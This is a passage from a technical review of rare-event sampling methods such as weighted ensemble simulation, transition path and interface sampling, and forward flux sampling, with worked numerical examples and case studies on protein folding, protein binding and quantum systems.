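The usual solution is to recycle walkers. Whenever a walker reaches B, the software moves it back to A with its weight unchanged. Imagine a single trajectory that restarts from A in this way for ever. It reaches B once per mean waiting time, so its long-run number of arrivals per unit of time is one divided by that mean. If the walkers' weights match the share of time this trajectory spends in each state, weight flows into B at the same rate at every moment. With J for this steady flow, the result is the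 Hill relation:

mean first-passage time = 1/J

The mean first-passage time, written as 1/k in section one, is the average time from A to the first arrival in B. For example, if a total weight of 0.00005 enters B during half a microsecond of steady flow, J is 0.0001 per microsecond and the mean first-passage time, 1/J, is 10 milliseconds. No walker has to run for nearly that long. With several runs, it is best to average their flows before taking the reciprocal, since a run with no arrivals would otherwise give an infinite time.

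The weights take time to reach this steady distribution. At the start they are all in A and nothing flows into B. The flow grows as weight spreads through the intermediate states, so measuring it too early usually gives too low a rate. Donovan, Sedgewick and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Stochastic Simulation of Chemical Kinetics Networks*, note that simple systems reach the steady distribution in the time they take to settle within one state, but complicated ones can take as long as the mean first-passage time. Each walker would then have to run about as long as a direct simulation needs to produce a crossing, and the method would save no computation.

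Reweighting shortens the time a weighted ensemble simulation takes to reach steady state. The software measures how much weight moves between each pair of bins and converts these flows into transition rates. It then calculates the bin weights at which inflow equals outflow for every bin, and rescales the walkers' weights to match. This treats the transition rates as constants, which is only approximately true while the distribution of walkers within each bin is still changing. The ordinary dynamics then continue, and repeating the correction can bring the weights close to the true steady state fairly quickly.

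Donovan and colleagues tried weighted ensemble simulation on networks of chemical reactions, the largest with 354 species and 3,680 reactions. Estimating mean first-passage times took 100 to 10,000 times less simulated time than with the Gillespie algorithm alone. Estimating the probability of very rare states at a given moment, which requires no steady flow, took 10¹² to 10²⁰ times less.

### Choosing bins and walker numbers

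Most researchers choose bins by intuition. For proteins, the usual coordinate is the root mean square deviation (RMSD), which measures how far the atoms are from their positions in the target structure. Aristoff and colleagues derive a better choice from two functions of the walker's state x.

The first is based on the local mean first-passage time, which is the average time to reach B from x:

h(x) = (mean time from the steady state − mean time from x) / mean time from A

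The value h(x) is how many more arrivals in B we expect in the long run from a walker at x than from one drawn from the steady state. If two walkers have the same h, their expected contributions to the flow are equal, so it hardly matters which one survives a merger. Bins should therefore group states with similar h.

The second function, v(x), measures how unpredictable a walker's near future is. Its square is the variance of h after the next interval τ, divided by τ, where an arrival in B adds 1 to h. Suppose the mean time from A to B is 10 milliseconds. Near the top of a barrier, a walker might be equally likely to end the interval an average of 2 or 8 milliseconds from B. The two values of h differ by 0.6, so their variance is 0.09. Deep inside A, the mean remaining time stays close to 10 milliseconds wherever the walker goes, so the variance is almost zero.

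In a long run, each bin adds to the variance of the estimated flow an amount proportional to

(W²/n) × [variance of h in the bin + variance of v in the bin + (mean of v)²]

where W is the bin's total weight and n its number of walkers. Grouping similar states shrinks the first two terms. For a fixed total number of walkers, the remaining term is smallest if n is proportional to W times the mean of v. A region with 99.9% of the weight and a v of 0.0003 should therefore get about as many walkers as one with 0.1% of the weight and a v of 0.3. In a system with a single barrier, this puts the most walkers on the uphill side, before the top.

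The same theory gives the largest factor by which the method can reduce variance, compared with the same amount of direct simulation from the steady state. This factor is the average of v² divided by the square of the average of v. If v is the same everywhere, the factor is 1 and the method cannot reduce the variance. If v is 1 for one ten-thousandth of the weight and zero for the rest, the factor is 10,000.

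Aristoff and colleagues compared two ways of choosing bins for a simulated particle moving in a two-dimensional landscape, where the flow into B was about 10⁻⁶. Bins based on distance from B gave a higher variance than direct simulation, regardless of the number of bins. Forty bins based on h gave a variance about 300 times lower than direct simulation. However, they calculated h from a detailed model of the landscape, and researchers studying a real protein must estimate it.

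For a steady flow, the committor is not the ideal coordinate for bins. If the path to B crosses two barriers of different heights, the committor can change very little across the higher one, so committor bins would group states from both sides of that barrier. For a single attempt with a fixed end time, the probability of success in the time remaining replaces h in Aristoff's variance formula. This probability is the committor when the state includes the time left.

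### Folding two small proteins

Ryu, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Weighted Ensemble Variance With Optimal Trajectory Management*, tested this theory on two small proteins, Trp-cage and NTL9. An earlier test on simple low-dimensional systems had reduced the variance 10,000-fold. For the proteins, they estimated h and v from a first round of weighted ensemble runs with ordinary RMSD bins:

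1. Group the protein shapes from those runs into many clusters, and measure how much weight moves from each cluster to every other in one interval. Walkers that reach B return to A, as in the runs. The resulting table of probabilities is a Markov state model.
2. Calculate each cluster's steady-state weight π and its values of h and v from the table.
3. Arrange the clusters in order of h and cut the list into bins so that the sum of π × v is nearly the same in each.
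4. Run the simulation again with these bins and an equal number of walkers in each.

A poor estimate of h or v makes the new bins less efficient but doesn't bias the new runs.

For Trp-cage, Ryu and colleagues used a simplified model that jumps at random between 10,500 recorded shapes. Its exact mean first-passage times are 9.03 microseconds for folding and 2.04 microseconds for unfolding. They made 20 runs with each set of bins. The new bins reduced the spread of the estimates for both folding and unfolding, and bins calculated from the exact model reduced it further. For folding, replacing the estimated transition probabilities between the same clusters with exact ones gave no clear improvement, so the coarseness of the clusters limited the results more than the amount of data did.

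NTL9 was a harder test because the simulation followed every atom of the protein. In a low-friction solvent, the protein folded in four of five runs with ordinary bins, and in three of five and two of five runs with two versions of the optimised bins. Five runs of each are too few to tell which bins were better. Ryu and colleagues suggest that the 100-picosecond interval may have been too short for their model to describe the motion.

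The second solvent had friction similar to water's. In such a solvent, NTL9 folds on a timescale of milliseconds, according to *Unsupervised Learning of Progress Coordinates during Weighted Ensemble Simulations*. Each run had 54 bins of up to four walkers and lasted 1,000 intervals, so no path could be longer than 100 nanoseconds. With ordinary bins, 14 of 20 runs produced folding, and their estimates of the flow spanned 35 orders of magnitude. With optimised bins, all ten runs did, and their estimates spanned 12.

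The difference in the number of successful runs is only moderate evidence, because all six failures would fall among the 20 ordinary runs about 6.5% of the time even if the bins made no difference. The narrower range of estimates is stronger evidence, but it still spans 12 orders of magnitude. The average of ten such estimates depends almost entirely on the largest few, and a single run could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Ryu and colleagues say the main goal for problems this hard is to get the order of magnitude right, and even the optimised runs do not do so reliably.

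The optimisation itself took fairly little computing. The 20 ordinary runs took 627 hours, and building the Markov state model took about 190 more. But the model depends on those first runs, and Ryu and colleagues know of no analysis that would reveal a folding route that all 20 had missed.

### Two proteins binding in water

In *Protein–protein binding pathways and calculations of rate constants*, Saglam and Chong (2018) applied the method to barnase and barstar, two bacterial proteins that bind to each other quickly. The simulation had about 100,000 atoms, including the surrounding water. It started from 100 arrangements of the separated proteins and kept 1,600 walkers running, pausing them every 20 picoseconds. After 650 rounds, the longest possible path was 13 nanoseconds and the combined simulation time was 18 microseconds. This took 30 days on 1,600 processor cores.

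They used two progress coordinates, the gap between the proteins and the distance of two key parts of barstar from their final positions. Partway through, they merged the bins for proteins not yet in contact, so that more walkers would explore the final stage of binding. The proof of unbiasedness still holds when bins change during a run. They didn't recycle walkers, so they could define the bound state after the simulation finished. To calculate the rate, they counted only walkers that had been unbound more recently than bound.

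The simulation produced 203 binding paths that were statistically independent by the study's test. The estimated rate constant was (2.3 ± 1.0) × 10⁸ per molar per second, a unit that includes concentration because the binding rate depends on it. The measured value is (2.86 ± 0.67) × 10⁸. The agreement supports both the sampling and the model of the forces between atoms, although errors in the two could have cancelled out.

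The ± 1.0 is a 95% interval calculated from the variation in flow within one simulation. Saglam and Chong did not repeat the simulation, so the spread between runs is unknown. It could be wider than the interval, because the paths fall into five groups with different starting arrangements and one group has almost all the probability. A second simulation might have given most of the probability to a different group.

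At the simulated concentration, the estimated rate constant implies a mean wait of about 2.6 microseconds, so 18 microseconds of direct simulation would have produced around seven binding events. Matching the reported precision would take about 20 events, or about 50 microseconds. By this rough count, the weighted ensemble method needed about a third as much simulation time to estimate the rate. It also provided far more paths to study. The reduction in simulation time is small because the proteins bind almost as soon as they meet in the right orientation. Aristoff and colleagues show that, at low temperatures, the greatest possible gain rises exponentially with the height of the largest barrier.

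### Pausing at fixed times or at interfaces

Weighted ensemble simulation pauses at fixed times, so every walker runs for the same simulated time between pauses, unlike trials in forward flux sampling, which vary in length. This makes the work easy to divide among processors. The simulation program only has to stop, save its state and restart.

With fixed times, successful paths also don't have to cross every interface in order. A walker can jump over several bins between pauses, or reach B by an unexpected route, and its weight still counts. But a walker may also advance and fall back between two pauses, so the software never copies it at its furthest point, whereas forward flux sampling saves the state at the moment of crossing. Missed advances make weighted ensemble simulation less efficient but don't bias it, except that a very brief visit to B can go uncounted if the software checks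 for arrivals only at pauses. Saglam and Chong recommend an interval between pauses long enough for at least one walker to enter a new bin.

A long-lived state between A and B slows both methods. In forward flux sampling, trials that enter it take a long time to finish, and in weighted ensemble simulation, the flow takes longer to become steady. Ryu and colleagues note that interface methods work best when every state on an interface has the same committor, whereas weighted ensemble bins for a steady flow should follow the local mean first-passage time.

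If an agent has a time limit, all the walkers at a pause have the same time left. States saved at an interface may have very different amounts of time left, because some runs reach it earlier than others. Forward flux sampling can still give the right answer, but only if each saved state includes the time already used.

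## How transition path sampling makes new successful trajectories from old ones

Forward flux sampling and weighted ensemble simulation start trajectories in A and extend them until some reach B. Transition path sampling starts with a trajectory that already runs from A to B, changes it slightly and checks whether the new trajectory still connects A to B. Repeating this thousands of times produces a random walk through successful trajectories. Christoph Dellago, Peter Bolhuis, David Chandler and co-workers developed the method in the late 1990s.

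In the hiker example, the investigator has a film of one successful crossing. They pick a moment in it, give the hiker a slightly different velocity at that spot, and work out both where the hiker goes next and where the hiker must have come from. If the new film also runs from A to B, it usually replaces the old one.

### Path probabilities and the acceptance rule

The random walk should visit each successful path in proportion to its probability under the unaltered dynamics. For a path X with states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, this probability is

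P(X) = (1/Z_AB) × h_A(x₀) × h_B(xₙ) × π(x₀) × p(x₀→x₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁→xₙ)

Here h_A is 1 for a state in A and 0 otherwise, h_B is defined the same way for B, and π is the stationary distribution. Dividing by Z_AB, the total probability of all successful paths, makes the probabilities add up to one.

The usual way to propose a new path is the shooting move:

1. Pick a state on the current path at random. This is the shooting point.
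2. Change the momenta of the particles slightly.
3. Run the dynamics forward from there until the system enters A or B.
4. Run the dynamics backward in the same way, by reversing the momenta, simulating as usual and then reversing the order of the states.
5. Join the two halves, and accept or reject the result. After a rejection, count the old path again.

The general rule for step 5 comes from Metropolis and Hastings. If G(old→new) is the probability that the move proposes the new path from the old one, the new path is accepted with probability

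min[1, P(new) G(new→old) / (P(old) G(old→new))]

Once the walk has settled, this rule makes every change from one path to another as frequent as its reverse, so the paths stay in the right proportions.

If the physical dynamics also have detailed balance, most of the terms cancel, because we can turn round every step before the shooting point. Apart from the constant Z_AB, a successful path's probability then equals π at the shooting point multiplied by the probability of generating both halves from there. The second factor also appears in G and drops out. In a simulation at constant energy, π is the same at the old and new shooting points, so the only remaining terms concern length. A new path that fails to connect A and B has no chance of acceptance, and any other has the probability

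min[1, L_old/L_new]

where L is the number of states in the path. The move picks a particular state with probability 1/L, so the reverse move is less likely to pick the shooting point on a longer path. Without the correction, the sample would contain too many long paths.

Small departures from the acceptance rule can bias the sample of paths. Some later versions choose each shooting point close to the previous one, which keeps the shots near the top of the barrier, where more of them succeed. *Revisiting Shooting Point Monte Carlo Methods for Transition Path Sampling* (Falkner, Coretti and colleagues, 2025) found that the acceptance rules in two such versions broke detailed balance. With corrected rules, the methods were less efficient than originally reported.

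### An accepted and a rejected move

van Erp, Moroni and Bolhuis, in *A Novel Path Sampling Method for the Calculation of Rate Constants*, used a molecule of two particles in a fluid of 23 others. The energy of its bond depends on the bond length r:

V(r) = 15 × [1 − (r − 1.62)²/0.25]²

This energy is a double well in the length r, with minima of zero at 1.12 and 2.12 and a peak of 15 between them at 1.62. A is the set of all states with r below 1.24, and B is the set of all states with r above 1.74. The path lengths in the two moves below are invented.

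Suppose the current path has 400 states, and the program picks one with r = 1.60, just short of the top. It changes the momenta a little and rescales them to keep the energy constant. In the backward run, the bond shrinks below 1.24 after 230 steps. In the forward run, it stretches past 1.74 after 269 steps. Counting the shooting point, the new path has 500 states, so the acceptance probability is 400/500 = 0.8. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, gets 0.35, and accepts the new path.

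For the next move, the program picks a state with r = 1.40 on the new path. The backward half reaches A again. In the forward half, a collision stops the bond stretching at r = 1.55, and it shrinks back into A. The trial runs from A to A, so the program rejects it and counts the 500-state path a second time.

Van Erp and colleagues save some work by drawing the random number before running the trial. If the number is 0.35 and the old path has 400 states, the program can stop the trial once it exceeds 1,142 states, because it would be rejected.

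The dynamics in this example are deterministic. Unlike forward flux sampling, shooting needs no added noise, because changing the momenta produces a different path.

Neither decision depended on how far the path had progressed from A to B. The program only had to recognise the two end states, so sampling successful paths requires no progress coordinate. The choice of shooting point still affects efficiency. If the program completely redraws the momenta at a state with committor q, Minh and Sarupria give the probability that the two halves end in different states as 2q(1−q), which is 50% at q = 0.5 but only about 2% at q = 0.01. Programs can learn the committor from the outcomes of earlier shots and use it to choose better shooting points.

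Smaller changes to the momenta succeed more often but produce paths that hardly differ from the old ones. Dellago, Bolhuis and Chandler (1999) found that accepting about 40% of trials was the best compromise.

### Why successful paths alone do not give a rate

Suppose a guard at the exit from valley A turns back 999 of every 1,000 hikers, chosen at random. Crossings become a thousand times rarer, but those that remain look the same as before and use the passes in the same proportions. We therefore can't tell from a sample of successful paths how often hikers succeed.

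The missing quantity is Z_AB, the total probability of all paths of a given duration that start in A and end in B. Dividing it by Z_A, the total probability of all paths of that duration that start in A, gives the probability that a path starting in A ends in B. For an attempt of fixed duration, this ratio is the success probability p. The acceptance rule contains only the ratio of two path probabilities, so Z_AB cancels. The sampling can therefore run without a value for Z_AB, but it does not provide an estimate of it either.

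The original remedy is umbrella sampling of paths. The researcher divides a progress coordinate into overlapping ranges and samples paths that start in A and end in each range. Neighbouring samples share the paths that end in the overlap, which fixes the relative probabilities of the two ranges. A chain of these comparisons connects ordinary paths, which end in A, to paths that end in B. For the two-particle molecule, van Erp and colleagues used eight ranges of the final bond length. Terrier, Marinica and Athènes (2015) explain in *Using Bayes formula to estimate rates of rare events* that the intermediate samples are necessary because a sample of successful paths contains no typical failures for comparison.

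So the rate requires a progress coordinate even though the paths do not.

### Recovering the rate with transition interface sampling

Van Erp and colleagues replaced the ranges with interfaces. Their method, transition interface sampling, inspired forward flux sampling, and both calculate the rate by multiplying the flux out of A by the probabilities of getting from each interface to the next. An ordinary simulation in A gives the flux. For each interface i, a separate random walk samples paths that start in A, cross interface i, and end either back in A or at interface i+1. The fraction that end at i+1 is the estimate of P(i+1|i).

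The shooting move needs only two changes. The program stops each half of a trial when it reaches A or interface i+1, and it rejects the trial if the backward half doesn't end in A or if the path never crosses interface i. The sample now includes paths that fail to reach i+1, so it can be used to estimate how often paths reach it, which a sample of only successes can't.

As in forward flux sampling, multiplying the probabilities doesn't assume that what happens after an interface is independent of how the system reached it, because every sampled path extends back to A. Forward flux sampling fixes the early part of a path when it saves a state, whereas a shooting move can replace that part at any time.

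For the molecule, the flux was 0.1196 and the probability of reaching B was 4.9 × 10⁻¹², which gave a rate constant of (5.9 ± 0.2) × 10⁻¹³ in the simulation's units. Umbrella sampling of paths gave between 5.8 and 6.3 × 10⁻¹³, depending on the path duration used. Transition interface sampling took about half as much computing time as the best of those calculations. It stops each path as soon as the outcome is known, whereas paths of fixed duration spend much of their time inside A and B.

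With a lower barrier, the molecule sometimes crossed the top several times before settling. Counting every first arrival beyond a certain bond length would have made the rate 25% too high, so van Erp and colleagues redefined both end states to require low vibrational energy as well. They estimate that the new method was then about five times as efficient as the old one. However, the new method requires B to be defined carefully enough that a path which enters it stays there.

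### Starting paths, correlated paths and separate routes

The random walk needs one successful path to start from, and for a very rare event the investigator may not have one. Transition interface sampling makes starting easier, because a path that reaches one interface can start the sampling for the next. The starting path need not be typical, but the investigator has to discard the early part of the walk, which the starting path still influences.

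Successive paths are also similar to each other, so 10,000 of them give less information than 10,000 independent paths. If a measured property has correlation c between one path and the next, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further move, M paths give about as much information as M(1−c)/(1+c) independent ones. With c = 0.98, 10,000 paths are equivalent to about 100 independent ones.

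Long paths make this worse, because small differences grow quickly in a chaotic system. *Preserving Correlations Between Trajectories for Efficient Path Sampling* (Gingrich and Geissler, 2015) describes how a trial then either loses all useful resemblance to the old path and probably doesn't reach B, or stays so close to it that the walk makes almost no progress.

A more dangerous problem arises when there are several routes. Suppose again that 95% of crossings use the northern pass and 5% the southern one, and the starting path happens to go south. To switch, the program has to shoot from a place where a small change can send the hiker over the other pass. If one move in 10,000 switches routes, a run of 5,000 moves has a 61% chance of never leaving the southern route. The sample would then contain only southern crossings, and the acceptance rate could still look normal.

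Running several walks from different starting paths helps if those paths cover the different routes. Minh and Sarupria describe a study of Mga2, a protein that assembles in a cell membrane, in which parallel walks found two routes. But they note that the benefit depends strongly on how the walks start.

Another remedy is path swapping, which *Elaborating Transition Interface Sampling Methods*, by van Erp and Bolhuis, introduced. The program runs the walks for all interfaces side by side and sometimes swaps the paths of two neighbouring walks, provided that each path satisfies the conditions of its new interface. Paths that only have to reach an early interface can change direction more easily, and swapping passes these changes on to walks whose paths have to get further. This only works if the routes are connected somewhere near A and the program runs long enough for the new paths to move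 up through the interfaces.

### Rejection-free path sampling

Ordinary transition path sampling throws away the trials that fail, although they contain information about how often the system turns back. Lazzeri, Bolhuis and Covino (2025), in *Optimal Rejection-Free Path Sampling*, keep every trial by making the random walk move between shooting points rather than successful paths. From a shooting point x, the program runs the dynamics both ways until each end enters A or B. It then picks the next shooting point y from the path X it has just produced, with probability

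b(y) / (sum of b over all states on the path between A and B)

where b is a preference chosen by the investigator. To see why no rejection is needed, suppose that shooting points occur in proportion to π(x)b(x). The chance of being at x, generating X and moving to y is proportional to b(x)b(y)P(X) divided by the sum of b along X, where P(X) is now the path's probability in equilibrium, whatever its end states. This expression stays the same when x and y trade places, so the reverse move is equally frequent.

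Lazzeri and colleagues set b to the inverse of how often the system visits each value of a reaction coordinate in equilibrium. This spreads the shooting points evenly between A and B instead of leaving most near the two ends. The coordinate is a neural network's estimate of the committor, and the estimate improves as sampling continues.

The resulting collection has far too many long excursions and crossings. To correct this, the program multiplies each path's weight by how often excursions reach that path's furthest point in equilibrium, and divides it by how often the sampled paths reach it. When ordinary simulations around A and B are added, the weighted collection gives rates as well as routes. Lazzeri and colleagues demonstrated this on theoretical examples and a molecular system. The method still depends on equilibrium, because the proof that no rejection is needed assumes that the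 physical dynamics obey detailed balance.

### Systems that do not run backward

The three-hut trail from section one shows what goes wrong without detailed balance. Nine in ten of the hiker's moves go clockwise. Suppose the old path has a clockwise move just before the shooting point. To make a new backward half, the program simulates the ordinary dynamics, which usually produce a clockwise move, and reverses the order, which turns it into an anticlockwise one. The new move has a probability of 0.1 on a real path, but the program generated it with probability 0.9. For the old move the two numbers are the other way round. Together they multiply the ratio in the acceptance rule by

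(0.1 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.9) = 1/81

Ten such moves reduce it by a factor of about 10¹⁹. For this reason, Gingrich and Geissler expect the acceptance rate in driven systems to fall exponentially with path length.

In the correct backward dynamics, the probability that a system now in y came from x is π(x)p(x→y)/π(y). This is easy to calculate for the three huts, because each gets a third of the visits. For a living cell, π is unknown, so the investigator cannot calculate these probabilities or the π(x₀) in the path probability.

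When the dynamics can't be run backward, one option is to keep the path up to the shooting point and rerun only what follows. This never changes the first state, and it rarely changes the early part of the path because most shots from near A fail. The fixed first state is not a drawback for a language model, since the prompt fixes it anyway, and the move then consists of regenerating the text after the shooting point.

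Crooks and Chandler proposed changing the random numbers instead. The first state and the random numbers completely determine a simulated path. The program redraws some of those numbers from their usual distribution, reruns the path forward and, for paths of fixed duration, accepts the new path whenever it ends in B. The probabilities of the old and new numbers cancel in the acceptance rule, so π is needed only if the first state also changes.

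For example, suppose a walker takes ten steps, each equally likely to go one place forward or back, and succeeds by finishing at least eight places ahead. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible walks succeed: the one with ten forward steps and the ten with a single backward step. Redrawing one randomly chosen step of the all-forward walk always gives another success, and doing the same to one of the other ten gives a success 55% of the time. Averaged over all 11 successful walks, the success rate is 59%, compared with 1.1% for walks generated from scratch.

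*Path sampling with Stochastic Dynamics* generalises this method by making the new random numbers partly correlated with the old ones, so that a move can change many steps slightly rather than one step completely. However, similar random numbers don't always produce similar trajectories. Gingrich and Geissler found that even very long trajectories stayed similar in a grid of small magnets that can each point only up or down. In a simulated fluid, where particles can be anywhere, the trajectories drifted apart.

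Unlike standard transition path sampling, variational path sampling changes the system's dynamics. *Variational Path Sampling of Rare Dynamical Events* (Singh, Das and Limmer, 2025) describes how the method adds a control force that makes the rare event common, then corrects for the force by weighting each path. The weight is the path's probability under the original dynamics divided by its probability under the altered ones. In the ten-step example, raising the chance of a forward step from 0.5 to 0.9 serves as the force, and about 74% of walks then succeed. A walk of ten forward steps gets a weight of (0.5/0.9)¹⁰ = 0.0028, and a walk with one backward step gets 0.025. If failures count as zero, the average weight over all walks is 11/1,024, the correct probability.

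Finding a good force is the difficult part, since with a poor one a few paths have nearly all the weight. "Variational" refers to how the force is found. If every driven path succeeds, the average logarithm of the weights can't exceed the logarithm of the true probability, so an investigator can adjust the force to make that average as high as possible. The investigator doesn't need to know the stationary distribution.

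### A quantum test of the noise-based method

*Transition Path Sampling for Rare Events in Non-Markovian Open Quantum Systems* (Pant, Müller and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of Crooks and Chandler to quantum systems whose surroundings have a memory. The test system is a model of N identical atoms in a cavity that leaks light. Its two stable states are a normal one, in which the atoms start at their lowest energy, and a "superradiant" one, in which they are collectively excited. Jumps from the normal state to the superradiant one become exponentially rarer as N grows.

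The light in the cavity acts on the atoms as random noise. Because the light has memory, the noise at each moment depends on earlier noise, and redrawing a single value would break that dependence. Pant and colleagues therefore redraw some of the independent random numbers used to calculate the noise, then recalculate the whole noise sequence. They accept a trial trajectory if it ends in the target state.

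Every path in the study starts in the same state and has a fixed duration, so the estimate is of the probability of being in the superradiant state at the end. An agent's success probability within a time limit is the same kind of quantity. The estimate still required overlapping ranges of a progress coordinate, here the average excitation of the atoms. The study used the same number of trajectories for path sampling as for direct simulation.

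| Atoms | Direct simulation | Path sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | (2.0 ± 1.4) × 10⁻⁶ | (1.0 ± 0.3) × 10⁻⁶ |
| 500 | no successes in 10⁶ runs | (1.8 ± 0.8) × 10⁻⁸ |

For 100 to 300 atoms, where direct simulation produced plenty of successes, the two methods agreed within 5%. The path sampling estimate for 500 atoms has a relative error of 44%. By the formula in section one, direct simulation would need about 280 million runs to match that, 280 times as many as path sampling used. For 400 atoms, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 11. Pant and colleagues leave open whether path sampling would beat direct simulation in other quantum systems, because that depends on finding changes to the noise that keep a path successful but make it different enough from the last one.

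## Wrong progress coordinates and how to find better ones

Investigators usually have to guess a progress coordinate to estimate a rate. With poorly chosen coordinates, forward flux sampling has given badly wrong rates in a simple model of nucleation and in a simulation of a folding protein. These failures don't contradict the proof that the method gives the right answer, because the proof concerns the average over unlimited samples.

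### A slow variable and several folding routes

The physicist Richard Sear studied a nucleation model with two variables, one fast and one slow. The progress coordinate followed only the fast one, and forward flux sampling failed to find the right rate.

Invented numbers show how large such an error can be. Suppose the slow variable has a favourable value in one of every 1,000 crossings of the first interface. From those crossings, the chance of reaching B is 10⁻⁴, and from all others it is 10⁻⁹. The overall chance is then

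0.001 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 10⁻⁷

and about 99% of successes start from a favourable crossing. An investigator who saves 100 states has a 90% chance of saving no favourable one. Even if the rest of the calculation is perfect, the estimate will be about 10⁻⁹, a hundred times too low. If one of the 100 states happens to be favourable, the estimate will be about 10⁻⁶, ten times too high.

The slow variable causes two problems. A trial that starts with an unfavourable value is less likely to pick up a favourable one on the way to B than if the variable changed quickly, and successive crossings share nearly the same value. If the variable changes about once every 500 crossings, then 1,000 saved crossings contain only two or three independent values of it. The investigator therefore needs a long simulation in A as well as many saved states. In a test on a particle moving in two dimensions, Allen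 and colleagues saved only every tenth crossing, which makes the saved states less alike.

Juraszek and Bolhuis calculated the folding and unfolding rates of the protein Trp-cage in water, first with transition interface sampling and then with forward flux sampling. The results differed by about four orders of magnitude. The folding rate from transition interface sampling agreed reasonably well with experiment, which suggests that the forward flux sampling results were wrong.

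Trp-cage can fold by more than one route. In earlier path sampling by the same two researchers, about 80% of paths formed the contacts between distant parts of the chain before the helix, and the rest formed the helix first. If the coordinate doesn't distinguish the routes, each interface has states from all of them, and a small sample at the first interface may contain few or none from the route that matters. Transition interface sampling is less vulnerable to this problem because a shooting move can still replace the early part of a path.

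Juraszek and Bolhuis thought the discrepancy probably arose because forward flux sampling is more sensitive to the progress coordinate. Saving too few states at the first interface would have the same effect, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the discrepancy alone.

### Unlimited samples and finite runs

*Homogeneous nucleation under shear in a two-dimensional Ising model* (2008), a study of a simplified magnet, states that with enough states at the first interface, the choice of coordinate should change neither the rate nor the transition paths, although it may change the efficiency. The study used the total number of spins pointing up as its coordinate without trouble, but it notes that others had sampling problems with similar global counts.

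A global count of solid molecules is the same for a single seed of 100 molecules as for 100 molecules scattered over many tiny clusters, but only the single seed is likely to grow. *Studying Rare Events using Forward-Flux Sampling* therefore recommends a local coordinate for nucleation, although it describes the method as fairly robust to a poor coordinate. The usual choice is the number of molecules in the largest solid cluster, found by classifying each molecule as solid or not from its surroundings and joining neighbouring solid molecules into clusters.

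In the example with the slow variable, the average over many repetitions is still 10⁻⁷, but about nine in ten repetitions give 10⁻⁹, and nearly all the others give 10⁻⁶ or a small multiple of it. Repeating the calculation a few times may not expose the problem. If ten repetitions use 100 saved states each, there is a 37% chance that none of them includes a favourable state, and all ten would then give the same answer, a hundred times too low.

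Some bad coordinates bias the estimate however many samples are drawn. Forward flux sampling assumes that paths cross the interfaces in order. The size of the largest cluster can violate this assumption, because two clusters may merge and make the size jump over an interface. *Forward-Flux Sampling with Jumpy Order Parameters* (Haji-Akbari, 2017) found that the conventional method can therefore underestimate nucleation rates by several orders of magnitude, and proposed a version that allows jumps. An agent's score can also jump over an interface if one command completes several steps of a task.

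### Measuring the landscape variance

The landscape variance Uᵢ from section two measures part of the damage from a poor coordinate. It is the variance in the saved states' chances of reaching the next interface. If the coordinate tracked the committor perfectly, every state at an interface would have the same chance of eventually reaching B.

To measure Uᵢ, the investigator runs k trials from each saved state and counts the successes. If every state had the same chance p, the counts would vary only through luck, with variance kp(1−p). Differences between the states add k(k−1)Uᵢ to the variance V of the counts, so

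Uᵢ = [V/k − p(1−p)] / (k−1)

In the invented genetic-switch example from section two, half the states had a 10% chance of reaching the next interface and half had a 30% chance. With ten trials from each state, the number of successes would have a variance of 1.6 from luck alone, but the actual variance would be 2.5. Dividing both variances by ten gives 0.16 and 0.25, so Uᵢ = (0.25 − 0.16)/9 = 0.01. Its square root is 0.1, a spread of 10 percentage points on either side of the 20% average.

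For the particle in two dimensions, Allen and colleagues used the horizontal position as the coordinate and placed seven interfaces between −0.7 and 0.5, with B beginning at 0.7. At the first interface, the chance of reaching the next one averaged 11.4%, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points among the saved states. At the last, it averaged 97.5%, with a standard deviation of less than one point, so the saved state a run started from mattered most near A.

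With 1,000 states saved at the first interface, this variation causes a relative error of about 1.6%, which running more trials from those states doesn't reduce. An error that small is harmless, but Allen and colleagues warn that more complex systems may behave worse.

A large landscape variance is a good reason to distrust a coordinate, but a small one is weaker evidence in its favour, because it covers only the sampled states and the next stage. In the example with the slow variable, favourable and unfavourable states might reach the second interface equally often and differ only in later stages.

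### The committor test

A more direct check is to select states halfway along the coordinate, start many runs from each, and record the fraction that reach B before A. A histogram of these fractions shows how similar the states are in their chance of reaching B first.

A good coordinate gives a histogram with a single narrow peak at 0.5. With 100 runs per state, chance produces a standard deviation of 0.05, so most fractions should lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the coordinate is poor, the histogram is broad or has separate peaks near 0 and 1. Separate peaks would appear if "three kilometres east" put half the hikers just beyond the pass and half in a blind canyon. The average would still be 0.5, so checking it alone isn't enough.

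The formula for landscape variance also works here, with B in place of the next interface. For example, if the fractions have a standard deviation of 0.15 with 100 runs per state, chance explains only a small part of that spread, and the true committors have a standard deviation of about 0.14.

The test needs relatively few runs near the halfway point because both outcomes are common there. It needs many more close to A, where the counting formula from section one applies. If the committor is 0.001, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 100,000 runs from a single state. Even a rough estimate takes thousands, as *Understanding Reaction Mechanisms from Start to Finish* (2025) points out. A coordinate can therefore pass the usual test at a committor of 0.5 and still be wrong over most of the way from A.

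### Reading committors from branched runs

Borrero and Escobedo found a way to get committors from a forward flux sampling run without any additional simulation. The run already contains trials from many states, and the successful trials lead to states with trials of their own. Starting at B, where the committor is 1, the investigator can work backwards one interface at a time. If k trials started from state s, then

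q(s) = (sum of the committors of the states that its successful trials reached) / k

Failed trials contribute zero to the sum.

Suppose ten trials start from s, and two reach the next interface, at states a and b. Four of ten trials from a reach B, and one of ten from b, so their estimated committors are 0.4 and 0.1. The estimate of q(s) is then (0.4 + 0.1)/10 = 0.05. Another state at the same interface as s might also have two of ten trials reach the next interface, but at states with committors of 0.9 and 0.7. Its committor would be (0.9 + 0.7)/10 = 0.16. This second state is about three times as likely as s to reach B, although both have the same progress coordinate and the same success rate to the next interface.

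Borrero and Escobedo then used least squares to fit formulas to these committors, with measurable properties of the states as candidate variables. For a model protein on a grid, they needed only a linear combination of two properties, the energy and the number of contacts that also exist in the folded protein. An investigator can use such a formula to place better interfaces in the next run.

The individual estimates are noisy. A state whose ten trials all fail gets a committor of zero, although the true value is probably above zero, and states that share descendants share errors. The recursion also can't estimate committors along a route the run never found. But every trial runs forward, which is convenient for agents.

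### Fitting a formula to single outcomes

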